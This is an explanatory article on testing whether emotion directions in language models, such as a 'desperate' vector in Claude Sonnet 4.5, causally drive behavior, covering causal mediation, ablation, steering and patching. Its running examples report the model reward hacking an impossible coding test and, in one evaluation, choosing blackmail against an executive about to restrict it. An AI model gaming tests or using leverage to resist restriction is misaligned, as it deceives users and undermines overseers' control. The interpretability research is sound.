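# Testing whether emotion representations drive a language model's behavior: causal mediation and ablation

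## What an emotion direction is and why its causal role needs testing

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. As a model runs, it computes large arrays of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record. In several models, researchers have found patterns in the activations that correspond to emotion concepts such as desperation, calm or fear, and they call such a pattern an emotion direction or emotion vector. Whether a model's behavior depends on these patterns is a causal question, so researchers test it by strengthening, removing or replacing a pattern during a run and checking whether the model's behavior changes.

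Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied such patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. In one task, the model had to write a Python function that adds up a list of numbers and passes tests of its output and speed. One test allowed 0.0001 seconds for a list of 100,000 numbers. Python's built-in function took about 0.0005 seconds in one run, and no legitimate solution could meet the limit. But the lists in the tests were all evenly spaced sequences, which a simple formula can sum almost instantly. In 30% of runs, the model cheated by using this kind of shortcut, which passes the tests without solving the task. This is called reward hacking.

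In one run where the model cheated, the "desperate" signal stayed low while the model read the task and made its first attempt. It rose as tests failed, was high when the model turned to the formula, and dropped when the tests passed. Repeated failure could produce this pattern even if the signal had no effect on the cheating, by raising the signal and separately making cheating more likely.

### Tokens, layers and directions

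A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it maintains a long list of numbers, the residual stream. The model's layers, its successive stages of processing, each read from this running vector and add to it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + u_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector that arrives at layer $\ell$ and $u_\ell$ is what the layer adds. Each layer's attention mechanism brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector at one token can encode that a test failed several hundred tokens earlier. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token and selects one. It then appends that token to the text and repeats the process.

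A vector of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. If $v$ is an arrow of length one, the amount of that direction in an activation $h$ is the projection $a = v \cdot h$, found by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. When researchers report that the "desperate" vector activates on a phrase, they mean that this number, or a similar one, is high there. This measurement is a simple probe, a procedure that estimates some property from activations, and it doesn't change the model's run.

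### The extraction recipe

To find their directions, Sofroniew and colleagues went through five steps.

1. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless".
2. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write one-paragraph stories about characters who feel each emotion, 12 for every pairing of an emotion with one of 100 topics. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through action, speech, bodily sensation and circumstance. In one "desperate" story a man whose rent check has bounced carries his game console and headphones to a pawn shop.
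3. They ran the stories through the model and recorded the residual stream at each layer, averaging over the tokens of each story from the 50th onward. By then the emotion should be apparent.
4. They averaged these values over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. This takes out what the stories have in common, such as being short fiction about people.
5. They recorded activations on deliberately unemotional dialogues and computed the principal components, the directions along which those activations vary most. They took enough components to explain 50% of the variance and removed from each emotion vector whatever lay along them.

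With $m_e$ for the average of emotion $e$, $\bar m$ for the mean across emotions, and $U$ for a matrix whose columns are the neutral components, the result is

$$v_e = (I - UU^\top)(m_e - \bar m).$$

The last step reduced token-to-token jitter, and the qualitative findings also held without it. Most of the published readings come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) had already used the core of this study's method, building emotion directions by subtracting a global mean from the mean for each emotion. Similar directions also appear in models other than Claude. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main axis of variation among the emotion vectors matches human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, with a correlation of r = 0.81 (1 would be a perfect match, 0 none). *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83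 in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) found a correlation of 0.72 in Gemma-2-27b, a model without any training as an assistant. However, he used stories written by Claude, so he recovered Gemma's representation of emotion as Claude portrays it.

A direction that sorts stories by emotion may be tracking words associated with the emotion rather than the emotion itself. A story that never uses the word "desperate" can still mention eviction notices and pawn shops. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the extraction method with static word vectors, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text. Barenholtz took 709 stories about twelve emotions, generated under the same ban on naming the emotion,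 and averaged the vectors of their words, without a language model processing the stories. On topics held out from the extraction, this assigned 41–51% of stories to the right emotion, compared with 8.3% for guessing.

Vocabulary cannot explain every result. Sofroniew and colleagues also varied a single number in an otherwise fixed message, such as the dose of Tylenol a user reports having taken, and fear-related readings rose as the dose became dangerous. An average of word vectors cannot explain this rise because the words hardly change, and Barenholtz says his test does not cover these graded scenarios. Looking up the text on which a direction peaks is a weaker check than it seems, because Hollowell found that at least 52% of his vectors peaked on tokens that, judging by their form, express no concept.

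### Emotion as content and emotion as condition

Even if the "desperate" direction does represent desperation, its activity could mean two different things. It could be concept activation, in which the model represents an emotion as content, for example because the text mentions or implies it. A reader of *Anna Karenina* represents Anna's despair in this way without necessarily feeling it. The activity could also be an operative state, an internal condition that itself shapes how the model acts across tasks, as fear does in an animal.

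One of the evaluations shows how hard it can be to distinguish represented content from an operative state. The model plays a company's email assistant and learns that an executive is about to restrict it and is having an affair. The "desperate" reading jumped when the model processed the executive's plea to a colleague to keep the affair quiet. That reading plainly reflected content, since the desperation was another character's. The reading was high again later, while the model reasoned in its own role about the few minutes it had left and decided on blackmail. This second reading might reflect an operative state, or it might equally reflect the same content representation, now applied to the assistant character's predicament.

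Sofroniew and colleagues use the word "operative" in a weaker sense, for the emotion concept most relevant to the current and upcoming text. Their main term is "functional emotions", which they define as "patterns of expression and behavior modeled after humans under the influence of an emotion", mediated by abstract representations of emotion concepts. This definition doesn't address whether the model feels anything, but the word "mediated" makes it causal. A model that wrote like a desperate person would not qualify if its "desperate" direction had no influence on the writing. Some critics require more of an emotion. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that the representations modulate output without reorganizing attention, decision speed and motivation as biological emotion does.

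### What the directions track

In a chat, the user may write in one mood while the Assistant, the character the model plays, is about to answer in another. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts with such a mismatch. In one, a user cheerfully plans to drive through the night after 24 hours without sleep. They took readings along the emotion directions at the end of the user's message and at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The two sets of readings were barely correlated (r = 0.11). Readings at the colon correlated more strongly with readings during the first 20 tokens of the reply (r = 0.87) than readings at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). So the readings at the colon mostly reflect the upcoming reply.

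Emotion directions also respond differently at different layers. In early layers, they respond to the emotional tone of the words themselves, so an emotion word produces a similar reading with or without "not" before it. By the late layers, the reading for the negated word has dropped to near zero.

The model also uses these emotion directions for characters other than the Assistant. The team had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI, giving each speaker a random emotion, and extracted separate directions for each party's emotion on each party's turns. The directions for the current speaker's emotion were highly similar whether the speaker was the human or the AI. The directions for the other party's emotion formed a second set, nearly at right angles to the first. Replacing the speaker labels with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave much the same result. The original story-based directions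 resemble the current-speaker set. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that when Claude writes a story, the vectors temporarily track the character's emotions and may return to tracking Claude's at the end.

A high "desperate" reading after the fourth failed test therefore means that desperation is relevant to the text the model is producing at that point, not that the Assistant has been desperate since the first failure. Human moods usually last longer than the events that cause them, and the team looked for a signal in the model that also persists. They generated dialogues in which a preamble gives a character one of 15 emotions and the character then expresses it, hides it, or talks about something else. They trained a classifier on the character's turns to identify the emotion and tested it on the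 held-out 10% of the data, where chance accuracy is 6.7%.

| What the character does with the emotion | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses it naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it | 76.0% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

Despite these promising numbers, the probe gave very low readings throughout a large collection of ordinary documents, and the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned to detect quirks of their synthetic dialogues.

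In a related attempt, the team tried to find directions for hidden emotions using dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion and displays another. The resulting "anger" direction instead responds to people saying "I am not angry" when they might well be. It represents the deflection of anger rather than anger kept inside.

A lasting emotional state could still exist in a form that these methods miss. It might be nonlinear, or the model might reconstruct it when relevant from stored information that attention retrieves from earlier tokens. Because a transformer can retrieve this information, it has less need than a brain to keep a state continuously active. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, repeats the caution that the probes apply to any character in context and reflect the current context and upcoming text more than any enduring state.

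### Why a correlated readout leaves the question open

A probe that anticipates the coming text will correlate with behavior almost automatically. If the model is about to write what a desperate person would write, the "desperate" reading should be high, whether the representation it measures helps produce the text or only reflects what other computations have already determined. The circumstances that raise the reading also make a shortcut attractive, independently of the reading.

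Suppose, with invented numbers, that we look at 100 runs of the coding task. In 50 of them the model has failed once. Ten of these show a high "desperate" reading, and 10% end in cheating whether the reading is high or low. In the other 50 the model has failed four times. Forty of these show a high reading, and 60% end in cheating, again regardless of the reading. Across all 100 runs, the model cheats in 25 of the 50 with a high reading but only 10 of the 50 with a low one. The reading therefore helps predict cheating, even though what it measures has no effect on cheating in this example. Comparing only runs with the same number of failures would reveal the mistake. But real transcripts differ in many other ways, including how close the model's reasoning has already come to the formula, and nobody can match them on everything.

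The observational data have this weakness. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote six versions of the blackmail prompt and ran each fifty times. Versions that led to more blackmail also had higher "desperate" readings before the reply began. But those readings are identical for all fifty runs of a version, so they cannot explain why some of those runs end in blackmail and others do not. The versions also differ in wording, which could also explain why some led to more blackmail.

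More transcripts of the same kind do not help much to establish cause. Those from Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, show that the pattern recurs, but they are as ambiguous as the earlier ones. In one run, Anthropic saw the "desperate" reading climb while the model tried to prove an unprovable inequality, and drop once it settled for a trivial special case. In another, a broken tool returned nothing 847 times in a row. The reading again built up gradually, but this run ended with the model drafting and redrafting an apology.

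Later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. Interpretability researchers knew of this problem well before anyone probed for emotions. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between decoding and use for a probe that reads truth and falsehood in the model Gemma-2-9B. They split the activations into thousands of features and ranked these twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to it. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing a random set flipped 1%. The probe direction as a whole did have a causal effect, so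 even a direction that drives behavior can consist largely of parts that contribute little to that effect.

Activations can also affect a model's answer when a probe recovers little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this for middle-layer activations in image models that count objects. It also reports late activations that no longer affect the answer, even though a probe can read the count from them accurately. A weak "desperate" reading would therefore not rule out an effect on the model's behavior.

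Comparing two runs with the same context but a different signal could separate the explanations. An experimenter can create such a pair by pausing a language model at a chosen layer, changing the residual stream along one direction, and letting the computation continue. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "desperate" direction in this way, cheating became more common. This result doesn't show how much of the original 30% cheating rate, measured in unaltered runs, is due to the signal.

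## Stating the claim as causal mediation

Researchers can use causal mediation analysis to state the claim "desperation drives the cheating" precisely enough to measure how much of the cheating is due to the "desperate" signal. The analysis divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that takes other routes. In the coding task, the cause is repeated failure, the mediator is the activation along the "desperate" direction, and the outcome is whether the model cheats.

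The claim has two links. Repeated failure raises the activation, and the higher activation makes cheating more likely. Adding the direction during a run tests only the second link. If failure did not raise the activation, adding the direction could still influence cheating, but the activation would not explain why failure leads to cheating.

The cause also needs a comparison, which determines what the experiment measures. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" shows how a model handles the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian translation shows how it handles the language. For the coding task, an experimenter could take a transcript with four failed tests and replace three of the failure messages with notices that the tests are still waiting to run. The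 two versions would share the task, the length and the code tried so far. If the comparison were an easier task instead, the measured effect would include everything else that makes a task hard. Either way, the result holds only for the kind of prompts tested.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let $f = 1$ stand for a transcript with repeated failure and $f = 0$ for the matched transcript without it. $M(f)$ is the activation the model reaches along the direction on transcript $f$. $Y(f, m)$ is 1 if the model cheats on transcript $f$ when that activation is $m$, and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call these quantities potential outcomes because they describe what would happen under a given condition, even if that condition never occurs. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many runs, so $\mathbb{E}[Y]$ is a cheating rate.

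The total effect is the difference that repeated failure makes when nobody interferes with the activation:

$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1, M(1))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0, M(0))]$$

Dividing it requires the mixed quantities $Y(1, M(0))$ and $Y(0, M(1))$, in which the transcript comes from one condition and the activation from the other. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, analyzed this problem for epidemiology, and Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, gave definitions that work for any causal system. Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The natural direct effect is what the drug would do if each patient kept taking only as much aspirin as without it. In the coding task, this is the effect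 of failure when the activation stays where it would have been without failure:

$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1, M(0))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0, M(0))]$$

For the indirect effect, Pearl imagines withholding the drug and giving each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. Any change must then come from the aspirin. The same step in the coding task is a sufficiency test. The experimenter gives the activation its failure value on a transcript without repeated failure and checks whether cheating appears:

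$$S = \mathbb{E}[Y(0, M(1))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0, M(0))]$$

A necessity test starts from the other end. The experimenter holds the activation at its no-failure value on a transcript with repeated failure and checks whether cheating disappears:

$$N = \mathbb{E}[Y(1, M(1))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(1, M(0))]$$

Necessity and sufficiency are matters of degree here. A necessity effect of 30 percentage points means cheating falls by that much, and some cheating may remain. The definitions imply that $\text{TE} = \text{NDE} + N$. $\text{NDE} + S$ equals the total effect in a linear system, but not in general.

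Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for $S$, but the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses it for $N$. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) also uses it for $N$, and calls $S$ the "pure indirect effect". A reader who meets the term in a paper on language models has to check the formula to see which effect it refers to.

Pearl also defines a controlled direct effect, $\mathbb{E}[Y(1, m)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0, m)]$, where the experimenter fixes the mediator at the same value $m$ in every run. Clamping the activation at $m$ gives this effect, which can differ from the natural direct effect and can change with $m$. There is no controlled indirect effect, because fixing the mediator cannot block the paths that bypass it.

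Ablation measures yet another effect, unless the activation happens to be zero when there is no failure. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified single-block transformer. In that model, the effect of patching a component depends on how much its value differs between two runs, while the effect of deleting it depends on its value in the current run, and neither effect bounds the other.

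### How the method reached language models

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought mediation analysis to language models to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI. They gave the model the prompt "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" (3.1%) and "she" (22.4%) as the next word, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, and this change is the total effect. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, a single entry in an activation vector, they kept the word "nurse" but gave the neuron the value it had taken for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but kept the neuron at its value for "nurse".

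They repeated this for 2,873 prompts built from 17 templates and 169 professions. In a related experiment, they changed the attention weights in the smallest standard version of GPT-2. This model has 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens. Changing 10 heads had as much effect as changing all of them.

Other researchers then applied the approach to new behaviors. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023), for example, measures how setting a component's output changes the probabilities of two competing answers to a sum. The range of mediators also grew. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), compares whole layers, single neurons, attention heads and directions. A layer carries so much information that changing it has many side effects, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated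 things. A direction can match one concept more closely, but there are infinitely many, so researchers need something outside the model, such as a classifier, to pick one. Emotion directions have the same problem, since they depend on the choice of stories and the averaging procedure.

Heimersheim and Nanda connect the two ways of copying activations between runs to sufficiency and necessity, and warn that neither result implies the other. Suppose a behavior occurs only when components A and B are both active. Switching on A alone then doesn't produce the behavior, but switching off A stops it. If either component is enough, switching on A alone produces the behavior, but switching off A doesn't stop it when B is still active.

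### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter runs the coding task in all four combinations and finds these cheating rates. All the numbers are invented.

| | Activation at its no-failure value | Activation at its failure value |
|---|---|---|
| No repeated failure | 10% | 25% |
| Repeated failure | 30% | 60% |

The total effect is 60 − 10 = 50 percentage points. The sufficiency test checks whether the activation can produce cheating without repeated failure. It compares the two cells in the top row and gives 25 − 10 = 15 points, or 30% of the total. A developer can use the necessity test to estimate how much cheating would go away if the activation stayed low. It compares the two cells in the bottom row and gives 60 − 30 = 30 points, or 60% of the total. The share of the effect that desperation mediates is therefore 30% by the first test and 60% by the second.

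The 15-point gap between the two results is an interaction, which means that the effect of the activation depends on whether the model has failed repeatedly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compute it from the same four runs:

$$\text{INT} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1, M(1))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0, M(1))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(1, M(0))] + \mathbb{E}[Y(0, M(0))]$$

In this example, the interaction is 60 − 25 − 30 + 10 = 15 points. The total effect of 50 points consists of 15 from the activation alone, 20 from repeated failure alone (the natural direct effect), and 15 that appear only when the two occur together. The mediated effect includes those last 15 points when measured by the necessity test but not when measured by the sufficiency test.

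The two shares can differ much more. *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) describes an invented training program that raises the rate at which students pass an exam by 46 percentage points, partly by getting them to do more homework. The extra homework alone, without the program, would produce only 7% of the improvement, but 30.4% of the improvement would disappear if the program stopped encouraging homework. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an extreme case from Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two have an effect on a disease only when they act together. The protein's share of the cure would be zero in a sufficiency test and 100% in a necessity test.

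Similar gaps occur in real language models. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) measures how far steering along a direction moves a model's answers from those typical of one class of examples to those typical of another. For one direction in the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, steering from inapt metaphors toward apt ones covered 29% of the distance, and steering the other way covered 77%.

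The sufficiency effect can also be larger. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Restoring one attention head in a run on an altered sentence raised the right name's score relative to the wrong name's by 2.58. Disrupting the same head in a run on the intact sentence lowered it by only 0.29. Redundant causes can produce this pattern.

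How large an interaction to expect depends on how different the two conditions are. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B,$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the mediator, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\bar{H}$ measures how far the rest of the network departs from a straight-line response. The interaction vanishes if either change is zero or if the response is linear. This explains why Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total when they changed only a pronoun. Repeated failure changes the content of a transcript in many places, so researchers cannot assume that the interaction will be small.

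The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. In the invented example, the activation alone triples the odds of cheating, and repeated failure alone multiplies them by about 3.9. If these effects multiplied, the cheating rate with both would be 56%, close to the 60% in the table. On the log-odds scale, where multiplying odds becomes adding, the sufficiency and necessity shares are 42% and 48%, compared with 30% and 60% in percentage points. An interaction measured in percentage points is therefore weak evidence that failure and desperation combine through some special mechanism.

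Shares can also be misleading when routes work against each other. Pearl mentions a birth-control pill that is suspected of causing blood clots but also prevents pregnancies, which cause clots too. Its total effect could be small even if both routes matter. Similarly, repeated failure might raise the "desperate" activation and separately lead the model to admit that the test is impossible. The total effect on cheating could then be close to zero while the necessity effect is large, and the share would be very large or negative. Reporting all four cheating rates avoids this problem.

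### Which assumptions fall away

Researchers who study people can rarely observe the mixed quantities. To measure the natural direct effect of Pearl's drug, they would have to give a patient the drug together with the amount of aspirin the same patient takes without the drug, which would mean testing the patient twice. Robins and Greenland showed that, even then, randomizing only the drug cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions.

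Mediation analysis usually assumes that nothing unmeasured influences both the mediator and the outcome. In the coding task, both could depend on how close the model's reasoning has already come to the formula, even if the failure messages are randomly assigned. The problem is worse if the cause also changes this shared influence, as repeated failure surely would. Pearl's 2014 paper shows that data on people then cannot determine the natural effects unless researchers assume a specific form for the equations.

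Unlike the drug researchers, an experimenter with access to a model's activations can set an activation directly. They run the model on the transcript without repeated failure, store the activation, and insert it when running the model on the transcript with repeated failure (the next section explains how). As Vig and colleagues point out, researchers can produce a model's output for the same text under any intervention. Shared influences no longer bias the comparison, because the experimenter, rather than the model's reasoning, sets the activation. But the inserted value still reflects the computations that produced it. If the model's search for a shortcut raised the activation, the measured mediated effect includes that route.

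The statistical assumptions are needed again when researchers set one variable but only measure the next. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the cause is steering that makes Gemma 3 27B more confident, and the outcome is how often the model declines to answer. The mediator, a shift in measured confidence toward the available answers, accounted for 67.1% of the effect. The experimenters did not set this shift directly, so the figure comes from a regression, and anything that affects both the shift and the decision to decline could distort it. Adjusting for question difficulty raised the figure to 71.0%, which helps rule out one such influence.

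### Which assumptions remain

Setting the activation along a direction shows that its value there affects the model's behavior, but not that the direction represents desperation. The direction might equally represent urgency, or the fact that a text has reached a turning point, and the four cheating rates would be the same.

A direction can change behavior even if the model does not normally use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this happens when a direction is the sum of two unrelated parts. The first part differs between the two conditions, but no later layer uses it. The second part can affect the output but is normally the same in both conditions. Copying the activation along the combined direction transfers the difference in the first part to the second, which creates an effect that does not occur in normal runs.

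The outcome measure also has to capture only cheating. If lowering the activation makes the model write broken code, the cheating rate will fall and the necessity test will appear to succeed, although the model has only become worse at programming. Recording honest solutions, broken code and refusals as separate outcomes would expose this. An automatic grader may also detect the usual shortcut but miss an unusual one. If the intervention shifts the model from one to the other, the measured cheating rate changes even when the true rate does not.

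Finally, the inserted value should be one that the model could reach by itself. $M(0)$ and $M(1)$ meet this condition because they come from actual runs, but an arbitrarily large multiple of the direction may not. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, points out that replacing activations with zeros takes the model outside its normal range by construction. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer copying values from another prompt partly for this reason.

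A value within the normal range can still be unusual in its context. If every ordinary run with four failures has a high "desperate" reading, the later layers have never processed four failures together with a low reading. An experimenter can check whether any unaltered runs come close to this combination. If none do, the 30% in the bottom left cell of the example might partly reflect how the network handles an unfamiliar input.

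### When the two runs write different text

The definitions above treat the activation as a single number. This works for Vig and colleagues, whose outcome is the probability of the next word after a fixed prompt. But a model may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning and code before it cheats on a coding task. Because the model reads its own output, the runs with and without repeated failure diverge after the first token that differs. By the 200th token, one run might be testing a faster loop while the other explains to the user why the time limit is impossible. The necessity test requires the activation the model would have had at this point without repeated failure, but the run without repeated failure has no matching point to copy it from.

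The text also becomes a route for the effect. If a higher activation leads the model to write that it is running out of options, that sentence can raise the activation at later tokens and independently make a shortcut more likely. It is then a shared influence that the cause itself has changed, which is the situation in which Pearl found that natural effects cannot be determined from data on people. With a model, the experimenter can still carry out any intervention, but has to decide which one answers the question. There are several workable choices:

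- **Change the activation only on the fixed transcript, then let the model write freely.** If the two transcripts line up token by token, every inserted value has a clear source. However, the model can still read the failure messages and may raise the activation again as it writes. A small necessity effect would then say little about the activation during the writing itself.
- **Hold the activation at one value for every new token.** This stops it from rising again. But the experimenter has now chosen the value, so the result is a controlled effect and not the natural one.
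- **Give both runs the same text up to the point of decision.** The experimenter then compares the probability of continuing with the formula. The runs stay aligned, but the test covers only one way of cheating, and the shared text may be something the model would rarely write in one of the conditions.

With freely written text, a single pair of runs shows very little, because a tiny change in the activation can tip a close choice between two tokens and change the rest of the text. Using the same random seed in both runs helps only until the first token that differs. Experimenters therefore have to compare cheating rates over many runs. Estimating the interaction takes the most runs, because the estimate combines the sampling error of all four cells. With 100 independent runs per cell, the invented 15-point interaction would have a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 32 points. With 400,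 the interval would be about 7 to 23 points.

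## Adding, removing, clamping and patching an emotion direction

To measure the cheating rates in a mediation analysis, an experimenter has to change how strongly the "desperate" direction is active and leave the rest of the residual stream alone. As before, $h$ is the activation at one token and one layer, $v$ is the direction, scaled to length one, and $v \cdot h$ is the reading along it. The experimenter can shift this reading by a fixed amount $\alpha$, or set it to a chosen value $c$:

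$$\text{shift: } h' = h + \alpha v \qquad \text{set: } h' = h + (c - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Steering shifts the reading. Ablation, clamping and patching along a direction all set it, and they differ only in where $c$ comes from.

### The interventions on a two-number activation

In an invented example, the residual stream has only two entries and the "desperate" direction is $(1, 0)$. After the fourth failed test the activation is $(4, 3)$, so the reading is 4. On neutral text the reading averages 1.5. At the same token of a matched transcript without repeated failure, the activation is $(1.2, 7)$.

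| Intervention | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with $\alpha = 2$ | $h + \alpha v$ | (6, 3) |
| Steering with $\alpha = -5$ | $h + \alpha v$ | (−1, 3) |
| Zero ablation | $h - (v \cdot h)\,v$ | (0, 3) |
| Mean ablation, with neutral average $\bar a$ | $h + (\bar a - v \cdot h)\,v$ | (1.5, 3) |
| Clamping at $c = 5$ | $h + (c - v \cdot h)\,v$ | (5, 3) |
| Patching along the direction | $h + (v \cdot h_{\text{other}} - v \cdot h)\,v$ | (1.2, 3) |
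| Patching the whole activation | $h_{\text{other}}$ | (1.2, 7) |

Positive steering shows whether a stronger signal makes cheating more common. It tests sufficiency only if $\alpha$ equals the rise in the signal that failure causes, which is 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 here. A larger $\alpha$ might produce cheating that repeated failure never produces through this signal.

Zero ablation removes the component of the model's activations along a direction to test whether the behavior persists without it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) both steers with and ablates a direction unrelated to emotion. Adding the direction produced responses that the study classes as derailed. Ablating it reduced the number of derailed responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 test items, and from 23 to 5 when the training and test halves were swapped. Ablating a random direction left 19 and 23, respectively. The derailed responses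 that remained after the real direction was ablated must have had another cause, or the removal was incomplete.

But zero ablation can move the reading away from neutral. In the example, it takes the reading 1.5 below its average on neutral text. Measurements in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) suggest why this can happen in real models. Jeong ran 20 unemotional factual sentences through several small models and compared the directions of their activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was 0.69 in Llama-3.2 3B and 0.99 in Gemma-3 1B, so activations in these models share a large common part, whatever the text is about. Any emotion direction that isn't at right angles to this common part will have a nonzero reading on almost any text.

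Mean ablation avoids this by setting the reading to its usual level, which tests whether the behavior depends on the reading differing from that level. The experimenter has to choose which texts define the usual level. Coding transcripts may have a higher or lower reading than neutral stories even when nothing goes wrong, so an average over coding transcripts without repeated failure is better than an average over neutral stories.

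Patching along the direction copies the value from a specific matched run. Of all these interventions, it comes closest to the $M(0)$ of the necessity test. The copied value varies from token to token, as it did in the matched run, whereas clamping holds every token at the same level. Clamping is suited to testing whether repeated failure still changes the cheating rate when the reading is held fixed.

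Patching the whole activation also replaces the 3 with a 7. That second number might encode which tests have failed, so a change in cheating would show that something at this layer and token matters, but not that desperation was responsible. If patching the whole activation stops the cheating and patching only along the direction does not, whatever drives the cheating there lies mostly outside the direction.

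### Why subtracting a direction is not ablation

Researchers often subtract an emotion direction to see what happens without the emotion, but subtracting too much pushes the reading past neutral. In the example, subtracting a vector of length 5 takes the reading from 4 to −1. Even a small steering strength can overshoot, because one direction makes up a small part of the whole residual stream vector, so a small fraction of the vector's length can exceed the reading. Sofroniew and colleagues give steering strengths as a fraction of the vector's average length at that layer. If this length were 100 and the reading 4 (again invented), a strength of −0.05 would subtract 5.

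Subtracting an emotion vector can push the model past neutral into another emotion, and which one depends on the vector. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the vectors for joy and sadness point partly in opposite directions, so subtracting one adds some of the other. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model continue a dialogue in which David has just lost his grandmother and a friend offers to help. With the "sad" vector subtracted, David answered that he was really excited. In a similar scene about his wife's infidelity, subtracting "angry" made him very happy. But in a scene where his marriage was collapsing, subtracting "desperate" left him "a bit overwhelmed" rather than happy.

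The same thing can happen in the coding task. When the team subtracted "calm" at a strength of 0.05, the model wrote in capitals and interrupted itself, which goes beyond merely lacking calm. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), joy and anger are the two ends of one axis, so moving away from joy means moving toward anger, and an experimenter who thought of this as "removing joy" would badly misread the result. Three blinded raters all recognized the intended change of tone, but the text stayed fluent only at the joyful end and broke down into garbled profanity at the angry end.

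Subtraction doesn't test necessity, even at a smaller dose, because it preserves the difference between runs. In the example, the reading is 4 with repeated failure and 1.2 without it. Subtracting 5 from both gives −1 and −3.8, so failure still raises the reading by 2.8. If the cheating rate were linear in the reading, subtraction would lower both rates equally and leave the total effect of failure unchanged. Ablation removes the difference by setting both readings to the same value.

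If cheating drops after the direction is subtracted, that still shows that the model cheats less when the reading is lower. This may be all a developer who wants to reduce cheating needs to know.

### One direction or a subspace

Ablating "desperate" alone may leave much of the relevant emotion in place. Sofroniew and colleagues grouped their 171 vectors by similarity, and the group of 32 that contains "desperate" also contains "trapped", "stuck" and "tormented". If, for illustration, the "trapped" vector had a cosine similarity of 0.8 with "desperate", removing the "desperate" component would leave "trapped" with 60% of its length. The model could then still represent the Assistant as trapped, so a null result would be only weak evidence that distress more broadly doesn't affect the behavior.

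Subspace ablation removes several directions at once. The experimenter collects the emotion vectors, finds a set of perpendicular directions of length one that span the same space, and makes them the columns of a matrix $Q$. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, use the form

$$h' = h - \beta\, QQ^\top h, \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1,$$

where $\beta = 1$ removes the whole component and smaller values remove part of it. The corresponding mean ablation is $h' = h - QQ^\top(h - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the average activation on neutral text.

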